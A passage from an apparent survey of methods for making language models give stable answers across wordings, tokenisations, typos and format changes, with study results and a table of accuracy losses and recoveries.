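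Zhang and Pavlick also built a biased training set in which the second sentence followed from the first in every pair with complete overlap and in no other pair. As training on this set continued, accuracy on the corresponding hard pairs in HANS dropped towards zero. This result, like those of Tu and colleagues, suggests that having counterexamples matters more than who or what wrote them.

### Training for stable answers

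Developers can also train a model on many versions of the same input. Ghosh and Jyothi fine-tuned Qwen3 8B on English science questions, each split into tokens in 30 different ways. Across all languages, accuracy rose from 78.3% to 81.8% with the usual split and from 71.8% to 74.8% with random ones. The relative loss in accuracy from random splits barely changed, from 8.5% to 8.6%, so the model became more accurate but no less sensitive to how text is split. Training on 30 copies of each question in the usual split gave almost the same accuracy with that split, 81.2%, but raised the relative loss to 9.4%. The varied splits therefore mainly kept training from making the model more sensitive.

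Sadrieh identified one reason training on many wordings may not produce stable answers. For each wording, training computes how to change every parameter to reduce the loss. For 57% of the parameters, the changes for at least two wordings were in opposite directions. Ordinary training averages these changes, which cancels about a fifth of their total size.

Sadrieh's methods keep only the changes in the majority direction. Suppose three wordings produce changes of +4, +3 and −1 to one parameter. Ordinary training would apply the average, +2. Sadrieh's methods ignore the −1 and average the other two, giving +3.5. One method first discards the smallest changes, and the other drops changes at random and enlarges the rest to compensate.

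Sadrieh compared these methods with three alternatives on four models from two families. Mixing paraphrases into the training data gave the highest accuracy but did not reliably make answers to individual questions more stable. Neither did two other methods, which add a penalty when a model's outputs or internal representations differ between wordings, and their gains didn't extend to test data that differed from the training data. Merging the changes made individual answers more stable while reducing accuracy only slightly, but he recommends it only when a developer fine-tunes all of a model's parameters.

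Another approach, which takes fewer resources, is to correct a finished model. In *Harnessing Non-Adversarial Robustness in Large Language Models*, Zhou, Aleshina and colleagues (2026) found that typos and format changes often push a model's internal values in a consistent direction. If typos lower the score of the answer "yes" by 2 on average, for example, adding 2 back will correct some of the errors. They estimated the shift for each input by comparing the model's values on clean and altered prompts, without needing the right answers.

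The table shows average results on classification tasks. Each loss is a share of the model's accuracy on clean prompts, and "recovered" is the share of that loss that the correction restored. "Text" covers typos, invisible characters and added markup.

| Type of change | Model | Loss | Recovered | Cost on clean prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Format | Llama 3.1, 8B | 26.2% | 20.1% | 4.9% |
| Format | Olmo 3, 7B | 16.7% | 67.8% | 3.7% |
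| Format | Qwen3, 8B | 17.9% | 93.4% | 2.9% |
| Text | Llama 3.1, 8B | 21.3% | 66.4% | 16.4% |
| Text | Olmo 3, 7B | 26.9% | 51.1% | 12.8% |
| Text | Qwen3, 8B | 2.8% | 55.2% | 1.1% |

Whether the correction improves overall accuracy depends on how many prompts are altered. For Llama with text changes, it restores about 14% of the original accuracy on altered prompts but loses about 16% on clean ones, so it helps overall only if more than half of the prompts contain such changes. For Qwen with format changes, it helps overall once roughly 15% of prompts contain them. Llama's results with format changes varied so much between tasks that the average recovery of 20% is a poor estimate for any one task.

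Zhou and colleagues included only tasks on which the changes had lowered accuracy by more than 1%, so the losses in the table overstate the harm on a typical task. The method also needs access to a model's internals, which outside users don't have for most commercial systems. On GSM8K, where the model has to write its own answer, correcting the early layers of Qwen3 8B recovered 63% to 69% of the lost accuracy, but the same correction in layer 32 made the loss much worse.
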